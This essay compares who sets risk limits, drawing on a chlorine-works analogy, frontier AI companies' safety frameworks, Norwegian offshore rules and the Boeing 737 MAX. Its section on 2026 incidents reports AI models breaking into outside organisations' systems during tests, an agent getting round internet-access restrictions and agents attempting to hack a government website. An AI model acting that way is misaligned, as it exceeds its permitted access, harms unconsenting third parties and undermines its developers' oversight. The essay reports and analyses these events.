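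Permanent harm is also a reason to wait, even if it is only local. If the board closes the works and later finds that it was safe, it can reopen it, having lost some profit, but it cannot undo a release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the precautionary principle, as European law defines it, allows protective measures when there are scientific grounds to suspect a danger but no conclusive proof. The owners therefore cannot demand proof of disaster before anyone restrains them. This does not mean forbidding everything that might go wrong, since waiting can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before a new drug reaches them.

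### Objections to the number and to its author

A resident who calls the board's limit unacceptable may mean that one in a million is too high, or that the board had no right to set the limit. The table separates these objections by changing one thing at a time. In the middle column, the board still decides, but it cuts the risk to one in 100 million. In the last column, the risk stays at one in a million, but a majority of well-informed residents have voted for it.

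| Reason for objecting | Would a much lower risk answer it? | Would the residents' vote answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm outweighs the benefit | Yes | No, though the vote is evidence of what they value |
| It overrides their rights for too little good | Yes | Only for those who agreed |
| They did not consent | No | Fully only for those who agreed |
| The exchange is unfair | Largely, since they would carry so little | Only if they also get a fair return |
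| Someone could reasonably reject it | Yes, if prospects are what count | Not by itself |
| They are at the board's mercy | No, since the board could raise it again | Yes, if they can also change the limit later |

Letting the right people set a risk limit does not guarantee a good limit. A town that depends on the works for jobs might vote to accept a risk of one in 1,000, but the vote would not make that wise or protect children who had no part in it. Although the board is the wrong body to set the limit, it could still choose a good one by making it stricter than anything the residents would have asked for.

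Some objections to who sets the limit are really objections to the limit itself. A resident may distrust the board only because its members profit from a higher limit and will probably set it too high. The company could satisfy her by letting independent engineers check its figures and lowering the limit if they found it too high. Her neighbour may think that nobody should decide how likely he is to die without answering to him, and he would still object if the engineers confirmed every figure.

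## How do frontier AI companies set their own thresholds?

The board of the chlorine works set a risk limit of one in a million a year for each resident. Frontier AI companies also set their own limits, on harms that could reach far more people, but these limits rarely include a probability. Instead, a company lists abilities that would make an AI model dangerous and promises stronger safeguards once a model has one of them. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published rules of this kind, known as frontier safety frameworks.

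### Limits on what a model can do

These levels of ability are called capability thresholds, and companies use them as a stand-in for risk. The chlorine company could similarly require an automatic valve on every tank above 50 tonnes. Inspectors could easily check such a rule, and whoever wrote it presumably thought a large tank with a valve was safe enough. But residents could not work out from the rule how likely a release would still be.

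Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published the first of these frameworks in 2023. A version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophe.
- It could stand in for the few world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.
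- Organisations rely on it so heavily that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

At the first threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. At the fourth, it promises to research better security, monitor its own development work more closely and publish reports. It also recommends that any company at the fourth threshold be able to show that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to follow this recommendation alone.

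Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compared other companies' frameworks as they stood in October 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of ability it tracked. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, recommended a level of security for each critical capability. Meta's strictest limit applied only if one of the catastrophes on its list would not happen without "this particular model", so even a very dangerous model would stay below that limit if a competitor's model could cause the same harm.

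### Who approves a model

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks of its models every three to six months and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then criticise. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

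Anthropic must have outsiders review a report if the trust asks, or if a model has crossed the fourth threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026, the trust has also had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the chief executive decides on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies. At Meta, a leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. At all four companies, the people who approve a model usually work for the company that will profit from it. The last of Hansson's questions is whether the decision-maker benefits from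 other people's exposure to risk. Here the answer is yes, though the decision-makers' judgement may still be good.

Anthropic says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs from the perspective of the world at large. This is the standard behind the social threshold, and a company that sincerely applied it would count harm it could never pay for. But Anthropic's executives weigh the benefits and costs, and nobody outside the company has a right to refuse. The executives can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside review, but people who depend on a limit that the company can rewrite every few weeks are in much the same position as the residents who depend on the chlorine company's board.

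### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, grouped the criteria into four areas and weighted the areas equally.

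| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

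Of the other eight, G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI had helped with its framework, scored 24 per cent. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18 per cent, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion. That score is nearly three times the median, so companies could close much of the gap without solving new scientific problems. The exception is analysing and evaluating risks, the area that covers how much risk a company will accept, where even the combined best practice scores only 28 per cent.

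No company in the study stated what probability of serious harm it would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Elon Musk's xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, and these definitions give only the severity. If the chlorine company promised to guard against releases that kill more than 100 people, the residents would still need to know how often it expected one.

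Nearly every company also scored zero for seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check risk limits at banks under the Financial Stability Board's principles. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer.

The companies have some excuse for avoiding numbers. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind they fear, so they have no accident record to work from, and a single precise figure would be misleading. But probability can express what someone knows, as Kaplan and Garrick argued, so a company could give a range, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 50", and explain why it was so wide.

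One headline claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model having goals its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. A careful person might use "very unlikely" for a chance of one in 20 or one in 1,000. If outsiders gained nothing from the American chlorine store, its shareholders would gain on average from building it at either level of risk, but shareholders and outsiders combined would gain only if the risk were one in 1,000.

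SaferAI's scores measure written promises, so they may be too low for a company with strict unpublished rules and too high for one that ignores its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual published account of a model's tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share results. A company could also score well for a clearly worded threshold that was much too high. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten, so its one-point lead over OpenAI doesn't show how the two compare now.

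### When a competitor's model is the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a product adds relative to a chosen baseline. Developers often use it sensibly, for instance to ask how much more harm a terrorist could do with a model than with a search engine. But Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had frameworks that explicitly or implicitly used competitors' models as a baseline. A company with such a framework might weaken its safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones, on the grounds that the world was already exposed to the risk.

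Whether that reasoning works depends on the kind of harm. Suppose two chlorine plants stand beside the same housing estate and one leaves its gate unlocked. A thief can already get chlorine there, so a lock on the other plant's gate protects the residents less than it used to. But a leak from that other plant is a separate danger, whatever happens at the first.

Williams and colleagues argue that a second poorly protected AI model leaves the total risk of deliberate misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. They also argue that accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, will probably increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. If developers could lose control of such models, having two might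 double the chance of a disaster or make things even worse, because the models could interact.

The total risk can rise a lot even when each company adds only a little. To use invented figures, suppose five companies each have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with good safeguards, and a 1 in 100 chance without them. If all five have good safeguards, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.5 per cent a year. If one company drops its safeguards, the chance rises to 1.4 per cent. A second company can then argue that the world is already in danger and that dropping its own safeguards would add less than a percentage point. If the rest reason the same way, the total reaches 4.9 per cent, roughly ten times the original figure, though no company added more than about 0.9 of a percentage point.

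Total risk can rise even if no company abandons its safeguards. Suppose six companies each release two models a year, and each release raises the total risk by 5%. After three years the total would be nearly six times as high, even if every company honestly judged its own addition to be small.

The comparison is also hard to make because a company has to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and competitors keep much of this secret. Companies have trouble judging even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not tell whether the model had crossed a threshold. A company that wants to save money or release sooner also has a motive to believe its competitors are careless.

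OpenAI's clause requires the company to rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective company in the industry, but the least protective company still determines how far OpenAI may weaken its safeguards. European transport regulators apply almost the opposite rule, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

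Anthropic argues for taking competitors into account because, if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but every company can consider itself careful, and the argument could be used to justify almost any risk as long as somebody else is taking a bigger one.

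The July 2026 policy does add some checks. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If it is clearly ahead in developing the most capable models, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise to delay ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

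### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

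Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. It kept its existing safeguards, and in April it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

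Still, Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Executives also had a reason to keep the earlier public promise, because breaking it would have been embarrassing, and they no longer have that reason. Williams and Freund were mostly critical at first but came to see the rewrite more favourably. They thought a company should admit its constraints rather than leave in place a promise it would not honour, and they welcomed the new Risk Reports. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without publishing more about their risks.

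They are probably right that honesty is better than a false promise. But Anthropic has admitted that it may judge the danger from AI to be unacceptably high and still go ahead, which is important for anyone at risk. Its reason resembles that of the founder who expects a competitor to build something just as dangerous if she stops. Anthropic did not say that investors had demanded the change, and a company owned entirely by a charity might have made the same argument.

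### Trustees, foundations and founders

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company materially affects. Directors can therefore delay a profitable model without claiming that the delay will make money. But only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a model could not sue on that ground.

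The two companies also have bodies that are supposed to restrain the shareholders. They differ most in whether they gain from the company's profits.

| Who | Claim on the profits | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | None | Can withhold approval if comparisons with competitors play a major role; otherwise acts through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% after a restructuring in October 2025 | Its safety committee can halt a release; it can also replace the company's directors |
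| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Much smaller than his share of the votes | Can stop a release as chief executive and controls the election of the board |
| Ordinary shareholders | In proportion to their shares | No direct power |

The earlier formula for owners who share the danger implies that people with votes but no claim on the profit would want the strictest limit. Anthropic's trust fits that description best. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. But it also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

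The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but most of its wealth is its stake in the company, so it has much more to spend on good causes if the company grows. An agreement with California's attorney general gives the Foundation's committee the power, on paper, to halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own thresholds. But at the time of the restructuring, the charity's and the company's boards had mostly the same members.

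A formal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he returned within days. The dispute showed that employees and a large investor could make a board reverse a decision without having the votes to do so, though that decision was not about a release.

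Founders control Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, as well as Meta. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of its votes. Founders with this much control could give up profit for safety without fearing that other shareholders would dismiss them. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The known decisions to stop or delay came from the companies themselves, and no comparable decision by Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation appears to be public.

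### Harm to organisations outside the tests

In 2026, AI models from all four companies broke into other organisations' computer systems. The table follows the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, an AI company | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible |
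| Anthropic | Three organisations, which it did not name | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | Another company | Meta attributed it to an error in setting up a test that an outside security firm was running |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |

The developers had chosen to run tests with dangerous models, and the security firm in Meta's case had agreed to take part, but the organisations whose systems the models entered had not consented. They were third parties to these tests, like the water company in the path of the chlorine gas, even if they did other business with the developer.

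These incidents were far less severe than the catastrophes in the companies' frameworks. A break-in that takes up a few weeks of one business's time is well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it still matters to the people who have to deal with it. A framework that covers only catastrophes does not limit how many of these smaller harms a company may cause. Most of the incidents happened during tests, so a strict rule about which models to release would not have prevented them.

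Outsiders may not even know which company to blame. In September the research group Transluce reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents behaved like others that Transluce had linked to OpenAI, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. A victim of such an attack would face the same difficulty as Hou's Chicago resident, who cannot prove which factory made her ill.

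Google's incident is the most worrying for anyone who relies on companies to report their own mistakes, because four months passed between the break-ins and the disclosure. Anthropic, by contrast, searched its own records and published what it found, which is better than how DuPont behaved over C8. But outsiders still have to trust that a company has looked hard enough and reported everything.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

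In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks in August. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in August.

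These decisions are good evidence that AI companies will sometimes give up time and money for safety, but weaker evidence that their thresholds work. OpenAI paused training after its agents had already gone where they should not have, and a threshold is supposed to stop a company before that happens. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted before the public had the model.

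Anthropic then made a larger concession. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would delay its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not ready by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

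Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway. But no limit that outsiders could check determined how long the delay would last or what would end it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for laws that would block models above certain capability levels unless safety had kept up, and that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

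The delay followed heavy criticism. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping with the work. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy shortly before it listed on the stock market. The Future of Life Institute accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. Public pressure may have contributed to the delay as much as the policy did.

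### What the share price shows about investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after its initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record. They rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the rise and notes that safety advocates who had once been close allies were criticising the company.

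If shareholders always pushed for speed, the price would probably have fallen, but a single day's trading has many possible explanations. Anthropic's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, so some investors may have thought the shares were cheap. Others may have expected new laws to slow its competitors too. Investors may also have feared a disaster that would ruin the business, in which case the delay was in their own interest.

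That last motive is real but limited, as the earlier formula for the shareholder threshold shows. Suppose releasing a model early would add $50 billion to the value of a company worth $1.3 trillion, and a disaster would wipe out the company. Its shareholders would gain on average as long as the chance of disaster was below 3.7 per cent (50/1,350), whether the disaster did $2 trillion of harm or $50 trillion. With $50 trillion of harm and no benefit to outsiders, the social threshold would be about 0.1 per cent.

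Comparing the companies does not isolate the effect of shareholders either. Anthropic has its trust, OpenAI has its foundation, and founders control Meta and Alphabet. Yet all four had models that broke into outsiders' systems, and all four had frameworks that took competitors' models into account. This suggests competition affects companies under every kind of ownership, though four companies are too few to show that ownership makes no difference. Competition and shareholder pressure are also hard to separate, because a company that falls behind has more trouble raising money and keeping employees who own its shares.

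Better evidence would be board papers, like those that lawsuits eventually produced about DuPont, showing what executives thought the danger was and what they expected a delay to cost. Without them, the best test of Anthropic's shareholders will come if the company extends its delay. Investors who welcomed a six-week delay may not welcome one of six months, particularly if competitors keep training.

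## If not the company, who should set the threshold?

Before frontier AI companies wrote their own limits on catastrophe, Norway required its offshore oil companies to do so. *Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, a regulation from Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, requires whoever runs a platform to set acceptance criteria for major accidents and oil spills. The criteria must cover the crew, the platform's main safety functions, pollution and "damage to third party", so an oil company decides how much danger is acceptable for people who have no connection with it.

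### Norway's oil companies

Norwegian regulators call the idea behind this rule internal control. The company that runs a platform is fully responsible for finding and controlling its hazards, and it presumably knows the platform better than any inspector. Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues (2004), in *Use of risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore industry*, wrote that the industry had already used risk analyses closely linked to such criteria for more than two decades.

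*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) examines the rule using expected utility theory, economists' standard account of rational choice. Like the calculations for the chlorine store, the theory weights each possible outcome by its probability, and the answer depends on whose gains and losses are counted.

Suppose an oil company can limit the chance of a blowout to one in 1,000 a year, or spend another 20 million kroner a year to limit it to one in 10,000. A blowout would cost the company 10 billion kroner, and would cost fishermen, coastal towns and the state another 30 billion. The stricter limit would save the company an average of 9 million kroner a year (0.0009 × 10 billion), which is less than the 20 million it costs, so the company prefers the looser limit. But society should prefer the stricter one, because it saves 36 million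 a year when everyone's losses are counted. Abrahamsen and Aven conclude that criteria written by the industry will not in general serve society as a whole. If anyone is to write such criteria, they think the authorities should.

Both researchers later worked on *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), a review for the regulator that gives another reason to expect weak criteria. An operator can always make a platform safer than its criteria require, but it has to spend money if the platform falls short of them. A strict criterion therefore restricts the operator's choices and gives it nothing in return, even if its managers care about safety. The review found that most analyses find risks far within the criteria, so engineers often use them only to confirm the obvious.

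The review also has some evidence that a limit set by the regulator seems to influence design more than the limits companies set themselves. The regulator sets a few criteria, including one chance in 10,000 a year for accidents that disable a main safety function, such as keeping an escape route open. According to the review, this limit does affect the design of new platforms. Engineers under pressure to save money choose sturdier layouts because they fear that a later explosion analysis will show a risk above the limit. The companies' own criteria for crew safety are often so generous that the calculated risk hardly ever exceeds them. These are consultants' impressions rather than measurements, and the two kinds of criteria cover different things.

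The regulator has since considered four options:

- Require good risk management, but no numerical criteria.
- Set a few criteria centrally, and let companies decide whether to add their own.
- Keep the present system with better methods, for example by making companies justify their criteria.
- Keep the present system, but dictate how strict the companies' criteria must be and tighten them over time.

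The last option, from Preventor's consultancy report *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko* (2021), is to require companies to include their risk criteria in the development plan they submit for government approval. A company with weak criteria might then lose its project.

Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Risikoakseptkriterier*, judged the four options against a long list of considerations, such as continuous improvement, transparency and practicality. No option was clearly best. They did not add up the scores, because that would have meant deciding how much each consideration matters. They acknowledged that another team might have scored the options differently. They expected companies to prefer the first option, which leaves them the most freedom. But that option relies on companies and the regulator wanting the same level of safety, and the 2012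 argument gives good reason to doubt that they do.

There is little evidence to settle the matter. Haugen (2021), commenting on the earlier review at a seminar, said that facts showing whether a regime works are hard to obtain, so people rely on assumptions about cause and effect. The regulator also has limited control over what companies do with a new rule. Ersdal, one of its own officials, predicts in the presentation *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria* that companies will probably carry on much as before whichever option the regulator chooses.

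### How three official limits came about

In Britain, the authorities set the limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in the nuclear industry a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The figures go back to a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, which sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it thought tolerable. It published them in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. It estimated that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs faced a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, and it divided this by ten to set the limit for the public. That limit was close to the average risk of dying on the roads, while a risk of one in a million was small compared with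 everyday dangers in the home.

If the same figures applied to the British chlorine works, the neighbour's original risk of one in 100,000 a year would fall between them, so the company would have to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. That means fitting the valve, which cuts her risk to one in a million. The board's own limit is therefore the same as the official one, but its own is the only one the board could raise next year.

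American aviation regulators want any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers worked this out from accident records, which showed that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. For new aircraft to do no worse, all such faults together could cause at most one accident in 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible faults of this kind, so each could cause at most one accident in a billion hours. Regulators settled the figure mostly with aircraft makers and other specialists, and passengers had little part in it.

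The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted more widely on its safety goals, holding two workshops in 1981 and taking public comments on its drafts. It then tried the goals out for two years before adopting them in 1986. Under one goal, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average risk of accidental death for people living within a mile of a plant. Americans had about one chance in 2,000 of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about one in 2 million. Koessler and colleagues note that the commission also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. The commission uses the goals when it writes general rules, so they affect individual plants only indirectly.

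All three limits are based on risks that people already face, so, like Chauncey Starr's figures, they may reflect what people endure rather than what they accept. British officials also divided by ten to allow for the difference between workers and the public, but that factor has no firmer basis than Starr's factor of 1,000.

Official limits on large accidents vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of how likely different authorities would allow an accident killing 1,000 people to be in any given year. The limits range from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The different activities may explain part of the gap, but a factor of 100,000 is hard to explain that way. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* also found significant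 differences between seven EU countries. Germany did not assess the frequency of accidents.

Such differences could decide whether the chlorine works may run. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident killing ten people is one in 100,000 a year, and every tenfold increase in deaths cuts the acceptable chance a hundredfold. For 30 deaths, the formula gives about one in 900,000. Even with its valve, the works has one chance in 10,000 of such a release, which is about 90 times the Dutch limit but just meets the stricter British figure for individuals. Another competent authority may well have chosen a very different number, so anyone who defends an official limit has to rely on how the authority chose it.

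### What authorities get wrong

An authority usually knows less than the company. An inspector can easily see whether a tank has a valve, but to enforce a risk limit she has to check the company's estimate of how often the tank will leak. Koessler and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators may have to make their own estimates. A regulator who cannot make them ends up accepting the company's figures.

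Governments may also profit from the danger. Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 per cent and owns two thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, so the state benefits from other people's exposure to danger, as the owners of the chlorine works do. In 2004, Norway partly addressed this by moving its safety regulator out of the agency that manages its oil resources. The United States had one agency collect royalties from offshore drilling and inspect the rigs, and split it up only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010.

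Even an official with no such conflict may come to see things as the industry does, especially if he hears mostly from companies and hopes to work for one later. Economists call this regulatory capture. The residents of the estate are poorly placed to prevent it, because each has much less reason than the company to follow the regulator's work.

A national authority also tends to count its own citizens first. In 2017, the American government cut its estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide from about $50 to between $1 and $7, partly by leaving out damage to other countries. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits on AI risk may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, because AI companies sell their services globally. About 96 per cent of the people who would die in a worldwide catastrophe live outside the United States. If an American regulator weighed American benefits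 against American deaths alone, its limit could be more than 20 times as loose as if it weighed the same benefits against everyone's deaths.

Authorities can also be too cautious, because voters blame politicians for accidents they allowed but rarely for benefits they prevented. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal-fired power stations replaced the plants and polluted the air. That is far more than anyone expected the reactors to kill, though the estimate depends on a model of what would have happened if the plants had stayed open.

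Strict limits can even make a single company less safe. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that safety budgets are finite, so a company may cancel more effective precautions to pay for meeting a limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, although the United States had one of the strictest official risk limits in any industry. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The strict limit, one in a billion flight-hours, applies only to failures classed as catastrophic. Boeing had not classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, so its analysis had to meet a much looser limit.

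The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to check such judgements, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. These employees understood the aircraft, and the FAA had too few specialists to do everything itself, but Boeing still paid the employees' salaries. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

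The FAA's decisions were not much better. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators did so a day later, and the United States followed the day after that.

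Norway lets the company set the limit, while the United States set the limit itself but let the company do much of the checking. A company that decides which hazards are catastrophic also decides where the limit applies, so the American arrangement is less safe than it looks. Several countries could ground the aircraft independently, which reduced the damage from one regulator's mistake.

### Aven's doubts about fixed limits

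Terje Aven thinks that authorities should write the criteria if anyone does, but he has long doubted that fixed criteria are a good idea. Aven and Vinnem (2004) proposed managing offshore risk without them, by looking for the precautions that achieve the most for their cost, broadly defined. In a 2007 article, he argued that fixed criteria have no stronger ethical justification than the alternatives.

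The usual ethical argument for a fixed limit is that it guarantees everyone a minimum of protection, however much money a company could make by endangering them. But the limit applies to a calculated risk, and the calculation may be wrong. Suppose a familiar platform design with decades of records and a prototype each have a calculated blowout risk of one in 10,000 a year. Both meet the limit, though most people would rather work on the familiar design. Abrahamsen and colleagues therefore want companies to consider how much they know and how well a platform would withstand surprises, as well as the calculated probability.

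Aven and colleagues compare the Norwegian options and give ethical arguments for and against fixed criteria. Such criteria treat people more equally and make it clearer what level of safety is defensible, but they can make it harder to balance all the relevant concerns, including other ethical ones.

This is a good argument against relying on a number alone. But whoever does the balancing must care about the people at risk, and Abrahamsen and Aven's argument implies that a company will give most weight to its own losses. The neighbour of the chlorine works cannot influence the board, so she may reasonably prefer a crude but binding limit to the board's subtler judgement. An authority could combine the two by setting a limit that no company may exceed and requiring companies to weigh further precautions below it, as Britain does.

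Ersdal suggests a test for when numerical criteria are useful. If different teams would reach the same result whatever methods and data they chose, knowledge is strong and numerical criteria can work, although specific technical rules may work just as well. If the teams would agree only when told which methods and data to use, numbers can still help but are not enough. For a prototype with little data and unproven methods, an analysis can only give insight and help to compare alternatives. Companies should then focus on caution and on designs that can withstand unexpected events.

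### Who could set a limit for frontier AI?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds for frontier AI, and better incentives than companies to choose limits that are good for everyone, because companies may impose externalities on society. Companies should set thresholds only if regulators have not. Setting a threshold involves deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much precautions may cost and how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. AI companies already make these decisions whenever they release a model, but mostly without stating them.

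They do not think a regulator should simply announce a number and ban every model above it. There are few past incidents to learn from, nobody fully understands how the models work, and some of the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of, so by Ersdal's test, knowledge of these risks is weak. Neither companies nor governments can make a good estimate alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable.

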